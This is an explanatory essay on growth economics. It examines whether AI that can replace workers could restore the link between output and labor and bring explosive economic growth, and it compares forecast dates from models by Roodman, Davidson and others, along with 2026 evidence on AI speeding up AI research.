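A break several times larger than any since 1600 would need a cause. One theory suggests a possible cause and also explains why the two records look so different. On this theory, growth accelerated while higher output led to more people, because more people had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth stopped accelerating when higher output no longer led to more people. If AI systems could do the work of people, higher output would pay for more AI systems, and growth might accelerate again.

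### When output stopped producing people

Higher output first stopped leading to larger populations in the richest countries, where fertility fell from about 1880 even as incomes rose. This change is known as the demographic transition. Davidson argues that extra output has since made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Population kept growing, but for other reasons.

Economists had already built this idea into models. In Charles Jones's 2001 model, people have fewer children once they are rich enough. In Oded Galor and David Weil's 2000 model, rapid technological change leads parents to have fewer children and educate them more. Both models produce a long acceleration followed by steady growth. Jones, Galor and Weil designed them to reproduce that pattern, so the fit is only weak evidence that they have found the right cause.

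The change came later for the world as a whole. World population growth peaked in 1968, and GWP growth peaked at about the same time. The theory predicts this, although catch-up growth also explains part of the peak.

### Steady growth from a growing number of researchers

The theory's account of modern growth is called semi-endogenous growth theory. It holds that each advance in technology is harder than the last, so steady progress requires a steadily growing number of researchers. In its simplest form:

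growth rate of technology = *A*^(φ − 1) × *R*

*A* is the level of technology and *R* is the number of researchers, measured in units that make any constant equal to 1. As in the knife-edge argument, φ measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers, and here it is below 1. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated φ at about −2 from twentieth-century American data. With that value, the exponent on *A* is −3, so after technology doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

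Technology can therefore grow at a constant rate *g* only if the number of researchers grows (1 − φ) times as fast. If researchers grow at rate *n*, then:

*g* = *n* ÷ (1 − φ)

With φ at −2, technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. The economy moves toward this rate without fine-tuning. If technology grows faster than that, research gets harder faster than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly, the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and growth speeds up. The value of φ affects the long-run growth rate but not whether growth is steady.

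### Accelerating growth when output creates labor

The result changes if the amount of labor depends on output. Suppose output is technology multiplied by labor, and each unit of output adds *s* units of labor a year:

*Y* = *A* × *L*

d*L*/d*t* = *s* × *Y*

Dividing the second equation by *L* shows that labor grows at the rate *s* × *A*, so better technology now makes labor grow faster. If a fixed share of workers do research, the number of researchers also grows faster, which further speeds up technological progress.

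The economy settles on a path where technology's growth rate is proportional to its level:

growth rate of technology = *s* × *A* ÷ (2 − φ)

The 2 replaces the earlier 1 because each time technology doubles, researchers must double the pace of progress as well as make up for research getting harder. The table shows a hypothetical economy on this path, with φ = −2 and technology initially growing at 1% a year.

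| Years from start | Technology | Labor | Technology growth | Labor growth | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 50 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 75 | 4 | 256 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 4,096 | 8 | 32 | 40 |

*Growth in percent per year, continuously compounded.*

Each doubling of technology takes half as long as the one before, so output becomes infinite after 100 years. If labor had kept growing at 4% a year regardless of output, technology growth would have leveled off at 1.3%. Research is equally difficult in both cases, so the acceleration comes entirely from the link between output and labor.

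A fixed input such as land weakens the result. Suppose land's share of output is *b*, so that *Y* = *A* × *L*^(1 − *b*). Labor then grows at *s* × *A* ÷ *L*^*b*. As the labor force grows, each worker has less land and produces less, and so adds less to future labor. Growth accelerates only if technology improves fast enough to outweigh this crowding, which requires:

*b* < 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

With φ at −2, land's share must be below one third for growth to accelerate. Kremer used one third as a high estimate for farming societies, so on modern estimates of research difficulty the old economy may barely have met this condition. Charles Jones found that a φ of 0.5 fit the last ten thousand years better, and with that value the condition holds for any land share.

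The difference between 0.5 and −2 suggests that the acceleration may also have ended because ideas became much harder to find. Davidson considered this and rejected it as the main cause. In the models he examined, growth at either value accelerates if labor depends on output and is steady if labor grows independently. He is probably right if land's share is small, but with a share near one third, a fall in φ could have ended the acceleration without any change in fertility. Roodman estimated a related measure of research difficulty. Fitted to data starting in 10,000 BCE, it implies that growth would accelerate even if population growth did not respond to output, but fitted to data starting in 1000 CE, it implies steady growth. The demographic transition is still the best single explanation, since it came at about the right time and broke the link between output and population growth that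 had sustained the acceleration, but the historical data can't rule out a contribution from harder research.

### A slower frontier as the default

This theory does not support extrapolating the frontier series at 2% either. If technology growth depends on growth in the number of researchers, slower population growth eventually means slower growth in income per person. Suppose technology is growing at 2% a year when the number of researchers stops rising. With φ at −2, growth falls below 0.4% within 75 years. Income per person would rise by about 77% over that time, whereas steady 2% growth would more than quadruple it.

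The slowdown could be more gradual, because countries can still move more of their workers into research, as the United States did in the twentieth century, and people in China, India and elsewhere can add to the world's supply of researchers. Even so, Davidson cites a projection by the economist Peter Kruse-Andersen in which growth in income per person averages 0.45% a year through 2100, without accounting for slowing population growth. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in income, and gives about a 25% chance that frontier growth stays at about 2% until 2100 even if population growth slows.

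Pietro Peretto offered a rival explanation in 2020 that does not depend on population. In his model, companies invest in research to improve their products, and the returns to that research are high enough that growth would explode if the number of companies were fixed. But higher profits attract new companies, which spread research spending over more products and enter at just the rate that keeps growth steady. If something similar happens in real economies, steady growth is a stable result of competition and could continue with a constant population.

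Davidson finds two of the model's implications hard to believe. It implies that the number of companies grows faster than the population, whereas a few large companies dominate many industries. It also implies that a government could make output infinite in finite time by banning new companies, as long as the existing ones kept investing a constant share of output in research. The model may also contain a hidden knife-edge, because it assumes that a company's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to the quality of its technology. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that growth would not be exponential if they rose in proportion to quality to the power 0.9. The general idea is still worth taking seriously, because some other balancing process might keep growth steady even if this one doesn't. In Galor and Weil's model, for example, faster growth lowers fertility, which then slows growth.

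### AI as labor that output can buy

Davidson illustrates the case for renewed acceleration by imagining that Google announces robots that can do any job more cheaply than a person. Companies could then increase total labor, human plus robot, by building more robots. Labor would again be accumulable, and the equations that produced the table above would apply, except that factories and data centers would supply the additional labor instead of families.

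The new feedback could also be much faster than the old one. Children take many years to become workers, and human populations rarely grow by more than 3% or 4% a year, which limited the old feedback's speed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that semi-endogenous theory implies a maximum sustainable growth rate near the highest rate of population growth, and that this matches the historical maximum of about 3%. Software, however, can be copied as quickly as companies can build or buy computers to run it.

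Erdil and Besiroglu also check whether diminishing returns to research would stop the acceleration. Using Bloom's estimates, they find that growth still accelerates if land and other fixed inputs account for less than 32% of output, almost the same limit as in the simple model. A modern economy should meet this condition more easily than a farming one did, since most of its output doesn't depend on land.

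They then show that explosive growth would not require new technology. They take the human brain's computing power to be about 10^15 operations a second, which costs about $15,000 at the hardware prices they use. If software could match the brain's efficiency, each AI worker would be so cheap compared with what it produced that investing 20% of output, a share many Western countries have saved, would be enough for growth above 30% a year.

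The result depends heavily on the $15,000 cost per AI worker. At $150,000, the same formula would require investing all output, leaving nothing to consume. Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and today's software may need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same work. The calculation still shows that explosive growth could come from a larger workforce alone, which is a useful reply to the objection that good ideas are running out.

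Partial automation has weaker effects. In a model where capital and labor receive fixed shares of income, Davidson finds that growth starts to accelerate only when capital's share passes about 75% in both ordinary production and research. He put the current share at 40%. More flexible models have no such threshold. In those models, acceleration depends on whether enough machines could completely replace a worker, however many that took.

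### Tasks that people still have to do

The strongest objection is that jobs consist of many tasks that depend on each other. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs surgery and nursing. Jones emphasizes this problem of weak links in his recent work, and economists have modeled it by treating the output of one task as a poor substitute for the output of another.

A simplified model shows how much these tasks matter. Suppose people do every task at the start and all tasks are equally important. Machines then take over some of them and can do unlimited amounts of each, while the workers they replace move to the remaining tasks. The most that output can rise is:

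(1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, a shortage of one task holds back the whole economy. The table uses a value of about 0.6.

| Tasks automated | Greatest rise in output if workers can move | Greatest rise if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
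| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |
| 99% | 119,000 times | 1,200 times |

The tasks that AI has not automated limit total output, and growth depends on how quickly the economy approaches that limit. If AI automated 30% of tasks over five years, growth could average 20% a year. The same automation spread over 25 years would add less than 4% a year. Growth would then fall back unless AI kept taking over more tasks. A decade of 30% annual growth multiplies output by 14, which would require automating about 64% of tasks if workers can move to other tasks and 82% if they can't.

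The ceiling is lower when tasks are harder to substitute. With σ at 0.2, automating 90% of tasks could raise output at most 18 times, enough for about eleven years of 30% annual growth. Weak links can therefore stop growth from accelerating indefinitely but still allow a period of explosive growth. The remaining tasks would prevent that period only if they were very numerous, very hard to substitute or slow to automate.

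The research group Epoch AI examined the same question in more detail with GATE, a model that simulates investment in AI chips and software as well as the spread of automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, and would pass 30% with about 50% to 70% automated. Potlogea and Ho then made the model less favorable to growth by adding doubts among investors, limits on how much AI companies gain from their own research, and workers who cannot change tasks at all. Growth still reached 12% with 40% of tasks automated, and became explosive around full automation.

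Two of GATE's other results are reasons for caution. With its standard settings, the model predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output. Less favorable assumptions about investors and research reduced this only to about 15% of output. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. It seems more likely that the model leaves out important obstacles to using AI than that investors are making an enormous mistake. It doesn't separately model robotics or how slowly companies adopt new technology. But it also leaves out general improvements in technology, which would make growth faster.

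In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh consider what happens as machines become able to do increasingly complex tasks. If there are always enough tasks beyond the machines' reach, people keep finding valuable work and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually pass it and wages collapse. Inputs in fixed supply may hold back growth and make the fall in wages worse. Today's automation gives little indication of which case is correct, because both look the same until machines approach the limit.

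Some tasks may stay with people because customers prefer a human carer or because the law requires a human decision. Regulation could also slow the use of AI directly. Erdil and Besiroglu think that blocking explosive growth this way would take lasting cooperation between countries, because a country that stopped cooperating would gain so much. Davidson similarly argues that explosive growth would need only one country to remove its obstacles. That may understate the difficulty, since the country would still need chips, materials and energy from others, and it would have to be large, or become large very fast, to have much effect on GWP.

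In 2021 Davidson put the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time for explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would lead to explosive growth at more than one third. Multiplying these gives a chance of more than 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even. Both figures are personal judgments about models that nobody has tested in an economy with AI workers, so the gap between them is less informative than their agreement that explosive growth is neither negligibly unlikely nor certain.

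### A forecast with a condition attached

On this theory, the long acceleration in world growth took place when higher output created more labor. The world record is therefore evidence about what could happen if AI restores that link, but poor evidence about an economy where higher output still doesn't create more labor. Davidson accordingly puts some trust in extrapolations of the long record if AI can replace workers very effectively, and prefers the standard projections if it can't.

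The series can't show when AI will meet that condition, because extrapolating a date from a curve fitted to it requires assuming that the link never broke.

Even after AI makes labor depend on output again, the old record would be a better guide to whether growth accelerates than to how quickly. Roodman estimated how strongly growth depends on output using data from an economy in which new workers had to be born and raised. A machine workforce that grows faster could make growth rise more steeply, while energy shortages or tasks that remain unautomated could make it rise less. If growth stopped accelerating because labor stopped depending on output, we should expect steady or slowing growth until AI changes that, so decades of steady growth are weak evidence against a later explosion.

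The date therefore depends on how fast AI progresses. In 2021, Davidson found no sign of an approaching growth explosion in economic data, and took this as a reason to doubt that one would come within about twenty years. The most important newer evidence is that AI systems have started doing much of the AI research that would bring the condition closer.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, made an early attempt to measure this effect by running trials of how much AI helps software developers. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models appeared to speed developers up, unlike models from early 2025, but the trial method had become unreliable.

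METR studied a whole company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave METR access to staff and internal data for eleven weeks. METR mainly used Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the central estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

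Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Much of the data also came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

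Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of AI ability began rising faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have improved as quickly. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so it already includes most of that change. This makes the later acceleration more impressive but doesn't show how much of that acceleration AI caused.

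If AI did roughly double the pace of progress, it probably made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power, and that growth in computing power had not sped up enough to explain the change. Algorithms would therefore have had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research labor has to increase by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally estimated about twelve. The agreement adds only limited confidence, because slightly different assumptions would change Cotra's estimate a lot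 and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

Thomas Kwa draws a more cautious conclusion from the amount of code that Anthropic produces, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Even if AI lets staff write eight times as much code, research may speed up far less, because it also depends on other work and on computing power. If coding once took half of a project's time and now took none, researchers could finish at most twice as many projects. Measures of code or of individual tasks are therefore a poor guide to how far AI has replaced research labor as a whole. METR's measure of actual progress is better, despite its uncertainty.

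Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the findings moved him strongly toward thinking that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, because it is already better at such research than he had realized and is improving faster. They moved him only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. He argues that progress could not have doubled if computing power were already a severe bottleneck, since the growth of computing power had not sped up. But a shortage could still develop later, and some improvements may work only on larger models, which need more computing power to train. Davidson expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast once AI does all the research, even if it doesn't accelerate further.

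In semi-endogenous growth theory, a single tenfold increase in the number of researchers raises technology growth tenfold at first. But if φ is −2, growth eventually returns to its old rate, with technology only about 2.2 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. To keep progress fast, the effective number of researchers has to keep rising. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where AI's contribution has to grow to maintain the new pace. Whether AI research restarts acceleration therefore depends on how much extra research labor each improvement in AI provides, and one year of faster progress is too short to measure that well.

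Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI doubling the rate of progress is a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

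Given this evidence, a forecaster should expect AI that can replace workers to arrive sooner than seemed likely in 2021, when Davidson put the chance of it arriving in time for explosive growth this century at only somewhat more than 30%. It is weaker evidence that the whole economy is close to meeting the condition. AI research takes place mostly on computers, produces results that researchers can test quickly, and employs people who know how to build tools for their own work. Most jobs have few of these advantages, and many require physical work. In GATE, growth passes 30% only after AI automates at least half of all tasks, and the model does not account for the robots that many of those tasks would require.

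## What date each record implies

A straight line through American income per person since 1870 gives no date for explosive growth, and neither do forecasts in which frontier growth slows.

Curves fitted to longer records give dates from 2028 to 2175. The choice of series explains part of that range, but the first year of the data and the forecast's starting growth rate matter at least as much.

### Four series and four dates

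Roodman fitted his model, in which growth rises with the level of the series, to four records that begin in 10,000 BCE. In the table, the explosion year is the year when the median simulated path, starting from the 2019 level, becomes infinite. Growth passes 30% a few years earlier. The last two columns compare the growth rate that each fitted equation gives for 2019 with the actual average for the 2010s.

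| Series | *B* | Median explosion year | Standard error (years) | Fitted growth, 2019 | Actual growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 48 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| French income per person | 0.95 | 2065 | 43 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

*Growth in percent per year.*

GWP and population have almost the same *B*, so growth speeds up with size about equally in both. Population explodes 128 years later mostly because it is growing by only about 1% a year, so each doubling takes a long time.

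Forecasts of this kind can shift by more than a century. Heinz von Foerster's 1960 curve had world population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Roodman's date for the same event is almost 150 years later, and most of the difference probably comes from the worldwide fall in birth rates that began soon after von Foerster published.

The French series is the only one of the four that represents the frontier. Roodman chose France partly because it was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times. The two prehistoric values are copied from the world average. The next value is an estimate of $1,050, in 2011 dollars, for Roman Gaul in the year 1, and then there is nothing until 1300. Coverage is good from about 1280 because the economic historian Leonardo Ridolfi reconstructed wages and prices from original documents, including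 records of work on Chartres Cathedral. IMF growth rates extend the series past 2016.

French income in 1820 was less than 1% higher than in 1400. It then rose 21-fold by 2019. The model fits a series poorly when it stays flat for so long and then rises so steeply. Matching the rise requires a high *B*, and with a high *B* even very slow growth soon accelerates. At the subsistence income of $400 a year, the equation for world income per person already gives growth of about 0.02% a year, roughly ten times the growth rate in the data between 10,000 BCE and the year 1.

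Roodman's model gets the past badly wrong. When he started the simulations in 10,000 BCE, the median path exploded in 6674 BCE for French income and in 6822 BCE for world income per person. The median path exploded in 1527 CE for gross world product and in 1831 CE for population, which is too early but close to the Industrial Revolution.

The model also fits poorly for a conceptual reason. It assumes that a series grows because people reinvest part of it. People can reinvest total output but not income per person, which is a ratio. For most of history, income per person stayed flat because population grew along with output.

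These problems make the French date very imprecise. The interval of two standard errors on either side of 2065 runs from 1979 to 2151, so it begins four decades before the data end. The 2028 date for world income per person has a much smaller standard error, but recent growth nearly rules it out. Income per person would now be growing by more than 25% a year if it were on a path that explodes in 2028, and it is growing by about 2%.

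The French result shows that the length of the record affects the date as well as the shape of growth. Extrapolating from the frontier's record since 1870 gives no explosion, but extrapolating from its record since 10,000 BCE gives one in 2065. Using the record for the whole world instead moves that date by only 18 years, less than half its standard error.

### How much history the forecast needs

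Roodman also varied the GWP data.

| GWP data begin in | One observation per decade after 1950 | Annual observations after 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | 2041 | 2060 |
| 10,000 BCE | 2047 | 2073 |

*Median explosion year.*

Adding 990,000 years of prehistory brings the predicted explosion forward by 6 to 13 years, while using annual data for the last seven decades delays it by 19 to 26 years. The forecast is therefore more sensitive to how the model treats the recent slowdown than to the prehistoric data.

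With annual data, the million-year version gives a 98% chance that an economy starting where humanity did would never take off, and only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Roodman suggests two explanations for this mismatch with the actual past. Humanity may have been very lucky, and only the lucky histories contain economists who can ask the question. Or the model may leave out something important, such as the development of language. The second explanation seems much more likely, and it is a reason to distrust a single equation for the whole human past.

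Removing old data changes the forecast more than adding old data does. Davidson refitted the model to gross world product series starting in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, and 1, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800 CE. Every version predicted explosive growth eventually, because growth was higher at the end of each series than at the beginning. But the median date moved later as the series got shorter, because the slowdown after 1950 made up more of the data. The probability of explosive growth by 2100 was above 50% only when the data began in 1300 or earlier.

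The forecast of explosive growth this century therefore depends on including data from at least some of the centuries before industrialization. A forecaster who thinks that modern growth began around 1600, and that growth worked differently before then, can apply the same model to the same GWP figures and still conclude that explosive growth by 2100 is less likely than not.

### Starting from the wrong growth rate

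The GWP forecast also starts from growth of about 7%, twice the actual rate before the pandemic. Davidson explains that the model predicts growth from the size of the economy, not its recent growth rate. Under the model, decades of slow growth are a run of bad luck that should end immediately.

A short derivation shows how much this matters. In Roodman's equation, without the random shocks, the growth rate is *g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*. A 1% rise in output therefore raises *g* by *B* percent. Output rises at the rate *g*, so *g* itself rises at the rate *B* × *g*:

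(1 ÷ *g*) × d*g*/d*t* = *B* × *g*

Dividing both sides by *g* gives an equivalent statement:

d(1 ÷ *g*)/d*t* = −*B*

The reciprocal of the growth rate falls by *B* every year. Reaching 30% growth therefore takes:

years until 30% growth = (1 ÷ *B*) × (1 ÷ *g* − 1 ÷ 0.30)

With *B* at 0.55, the answer depends heavily on the starting rate. Davidson simulated the same three cases with the shocks included and got similar results.

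| Growth in 2020 | Where the rate comes from | Years until 30% growth | Year from the formula | Davidson's simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Roodman's fitted model | 20 | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | Recent GWP growth | 46 | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | Frontier income per person | 85 | 2105 | about 2110 |

Most of the 85 years pass while growth is still slow. The growth rate takes 45 years to rise from 2% to 4%, 23 from 4% to 8%, 11 from 8% to 16%, and 5 from 16% to 30%. A model that starts at 7% leaves out the first 65 years.

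The natural starting point for a forecast of GWP is 3.5%, because GWP was growing at that rate. The 2% case suits someone who thinks population growth and catch-up are temporary and wants to know how long frontier growth alone would take. Davidson does not argue that either adjustment improves the model, since growth might really have been unusually slow in recent decades and might partly return to the old trend. But based on past data alone, he would put more weight on the adjusted dates than on 2043.

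By the same formula, growth that starts at 3% in 2026 becomes explosive (30% a year) by 2100 only if *B* is at least 0.41. Roodman's preferred estimate of 0.55 is well above that, but his estimate from annual data, 0.43, is barely above it. With Davidson's estimate of 0.03 for GWP since 1800, reaching 30% would take about a thousand years. The historical evidence that growth accelerates is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it accelerates fast enough to become explosive before 2100.

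### The growth-multiplier model

Davidson built a second model that starts from current growth. It divides history into periods in which GWP rises by the same factor, usually 1.6, and calculates average growth in each period. It then divides each period's growth rate by the previous period's to get a list of multipliers. For example, if growth was 2% in one period and 3% in the next, the multiplier is 1.5.

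To forecast, the model multiplies the current growth rate by a multiplier drawn at random from the list. GWP grows at this new rate until it has risen by another factor of 1.6, when the model draws again. A period of slow growth therefore lowers all later growth, whereas in Roodman's model growth returns at once to the rate that matches the size of the economy.

Historically, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. If it rose by exactly that much at every doubling, growth would take a little over 70 years to go from 3% to 30%. If the change is instead drawn at random for each doubling, the wait can be much shorter or longer, and one low draw early on adds decades.

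Davidson also gives older periods less weight because he considers them less relevant to the present. In his preferred version, an observation's weight falls by 10% each time GWP halves going back in time, so an observation from 1820 has 53% of the weight of one from 2000, and one from 3000 BCE has 23%.

| Probability of explosive growth | Roodman's model | Growth-multiplier model, preferred version |
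|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2034 | by 2036 |
| 50% | by 2043 | by 2093 |
| 70% | by 2050 | by 2200 |
| 90% | by 2065 | never reached |

The two models almost agree on the earliest plausible date. Their medians differ by half a century and their later percentiles by much more, and the growth-multiplier model gives a 15% chance that explosive growth never happens. If older data isn't given less weight, that model's median is 2082, with an 80% range from 2035 to 2870. So most of the delay comes from starting at the current growth rate, and only about a decade comes from giving older data less weight.

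A steeper discount would add much more.

| Reduction in weight per halving of GWP | Weight of 1820 relative to 2000 | Delay to the median date |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 4 years |
| 10% | 53% | 10 years |
| 15% | 38% | 21 years |
| 20% | 26% | 46 years |

Davidson considers a discount of 20% or more unreasonable because it makes a forecast for many decades depend mainly on the last fifty years. The objection is fair if the same process has driven growth throughout, but less convincing if the demographic transition ended the acceleration, as he believes. Data from before the transition would then deserve very little weight until AI restores the link, and full weight afterward. He acknowledges that a fixed discount may be a poor compromise between these two cases.

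The model's rules also have little basis in theory, and its assumption that a slow period permanently lowers growth is probably too strong. Davidson expects at least some return to the older trend, which would put the right answer between the two models. The growth-multiplier model is still more useful for estimating a date, because any forecast for the next few decades should start from the world's current growth rate.

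### Growth since 2019

Roodman's data end in 2019, so the years since then are a small new test. In October 2026, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026, according to Hou (2026), *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the IMF's earlier figures, the world economy shrank about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020, rebounded by more than 6% in 2021 and grew about 3.5% a year from 2022 to 2024. Including the 2026 forecast, growth from 2020 to 2026 averages about 3% a year.

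Starting from output in 2019, Roodman's equation without shocks implies growth rising from 7% to almost 10% a year by 2026. World output would then be 80% larger in 2026 than in 2019, but it is actually about 23% larger. The comparison is fair because Roodman also used IMF growth rates for the last years of his series.

The American economy grew by about 2.3% a year over the same period, and the IMF expects the same rate for 2026 and 2027. Population grew by roughly 0.6% a year, so income per person grew by about 1.7%. This is a little below the 2% line and equal to the average since 1820. The 2% line would have overestimated income in 2026 by only about 2%.

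The frontier record clearly did better, but this was an easy test. Any forecast of no change will do well until something changes, and a forecast that assumes growth moves in steps would have done just as well if it began with the current rate. Seven years without acceleration therefore count much more against Roodman's 2047 date than against a step or an AI-driven rise in the 2040s.

The length of the slowdown is more informative than the last seven years alone. Davidson compares it with earlier periods in which world growth failed to accelerate. Between 200 BCE and 1000 CE, the economy grew more slowly than in the previous thousand years, expanding by a factor of only 1.7. Between 1200 and 1400 it did not grow at all. From 1970 to 2020 it grew by a factor of 5.4 without accelerating. The current slowdown is shorter than the earlier ones in years but much longer when measured by how much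 the economy has grown, which is the measure that matters in Roodman's model. Davidson takes this as weak evidence that the slowdown has a systematic cause. The evidence is stronger at the frontier, where growth has been steady for about 120 years while output rose 10- to 15-fold.

A forecast anchored to the current growth rate also moves one year later for every year that growth stays constant. Putting 3% growth in 2026 into the formula gives 30% growth in about 2080, whereas the same rate in 2000 would have given a date in the mid-2050s.

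AI has so far affected these figures mostly through spending on data centers and chips. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the AI investment boom helped the IMF raise its 2026 forecast by 0.1 percentage points, despite a conflict in the Middle East. According to Hou, the IMF considers it an open question whether this investment will lead to faster productivity growth. A construction boom can raise growth for a few years without making it accelerate, so the GWP figures do not yet show the feedback that would lead to 30% growth.

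### Dates from AI progress

In 2021, Davidson put the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any task a highly skilled person can do remotely, at about 45% by 2080. He did not base this estimate on a GWP curve. He gave most weight to Ajeya Cotra's analysis of when the computing power needed for transformative AI would become affordable, which gave a probability of 70% by 2080 in its central version and 40% in its most cautious one. Davidson's own reading of the analysis was closer to the cautious version. He gave less weight to a survey of AI researchers and to a simple estimate of how often research fields achieve ambitious goals.

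He then put the chance that such AI would cause explosive growth at about 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without AI raises the total to about 30% by 2100. These central estimates are higher than the minimum figures behind his claim that explosive growth was more than 10% likely. He added that on another day he might have put the total at 15% or 60%.

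Current forecasts from people who build AI are much earlier. In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By minimal AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means AI that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

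Legg's forecast for human-level AI has been stable since 2011, when he already centered it on 2028. Between 2000 and 2019, new GWP data moved Roodman's explosion date from 2031 to 2047. A stable forecast can still be wrong, and Legg and Hassabis both lead a company that aims to build such systems. But AI progress since 2011 has at least not forced Legg to keep postponing his date, while slow growth has pushed back the date extrapolated from GWP.

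These forecasts concern a different event from explosive growth. Minimal AGI would match typical people and Davidson's virtual worker would match highly skilled ones, but neither includes the robots an economy would need for physical work. If the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 is now 90% instead of 45%, Davidson's calculation puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 55%. Most of the remaining doubt is then about whether such AI would lead to explosive growth.

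| Basis of the forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US income per person since 1870 | 30% growth | None |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, starting from 7% growth in 2020 | 30% growth | 2043 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, starting from 3% growth in 2026 | 30% growth | About 2080 |
| Growth-multiplier model, preferred version | 30% growth | 2093 |
| Hanson's growth modes | Next growth mode | From 1963 to 2162, depending on the version |
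| Cotra's draft report | Transformative AI | 50% by 2050 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Davidson would give the GWP extrapolation little weight in forecasting AI. He rejects the argument that transformative AI should arrive within decades because the long record points to 30% growth by then and AI is the only plausible cause. The same reasoning would have misled people for decades, because the predicted date kept receding. The model also starts from 7% growth, so it assumes that the world is already halfway, on a logarithmic scale, from the frontier's 2% to 24%, a rate that would count as transformative.

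His most important reason is that the argument is circular. Getting a date from the curve requires assuming that AI has already restored the link between output and labor, so the curve can't also be used to predict when that AI will arrive. Better anchoring would fix the first two problems but not the circularity.

A forecaster can instead estimate when suitable AI will arrive and apply the growth model only from then on. In Davidson's example, AI begins to affect growth after three decades, which moves the growth-multiplier median from 2082 to about 2110. If the AI arrived in 2028, the same method would give a date of around 2090. Even with a forecast as early as Legg's, explosive growth would be more than sixty years away, because the model would still have growth accelerate only as fast as it did when new workers had to be born and raised.

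That seems too slow for workers that companies can copy. But for growth to rise from 3% in 2026 to 30% in 2040, *B* would have to be about 2.1, nearly four times Roodman's estimate for GWP. Expecting explosive growth soon after human-level AI therefore means predicting a much sharper acceleration than the GWP record shows. Over a few decades, it would look more like one of Hanson's steps than a continuation of Roodman's curve. Neither growth record contains an example of such an acceleration, so the case for it has to come from how quickly AI systems can multiply, improve and take over work.

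AI capable of driving such growth could also exist for years before its effects appeared in GWP figures, because companies would need time to adopt it and to build the factories, power plants and robots it required.
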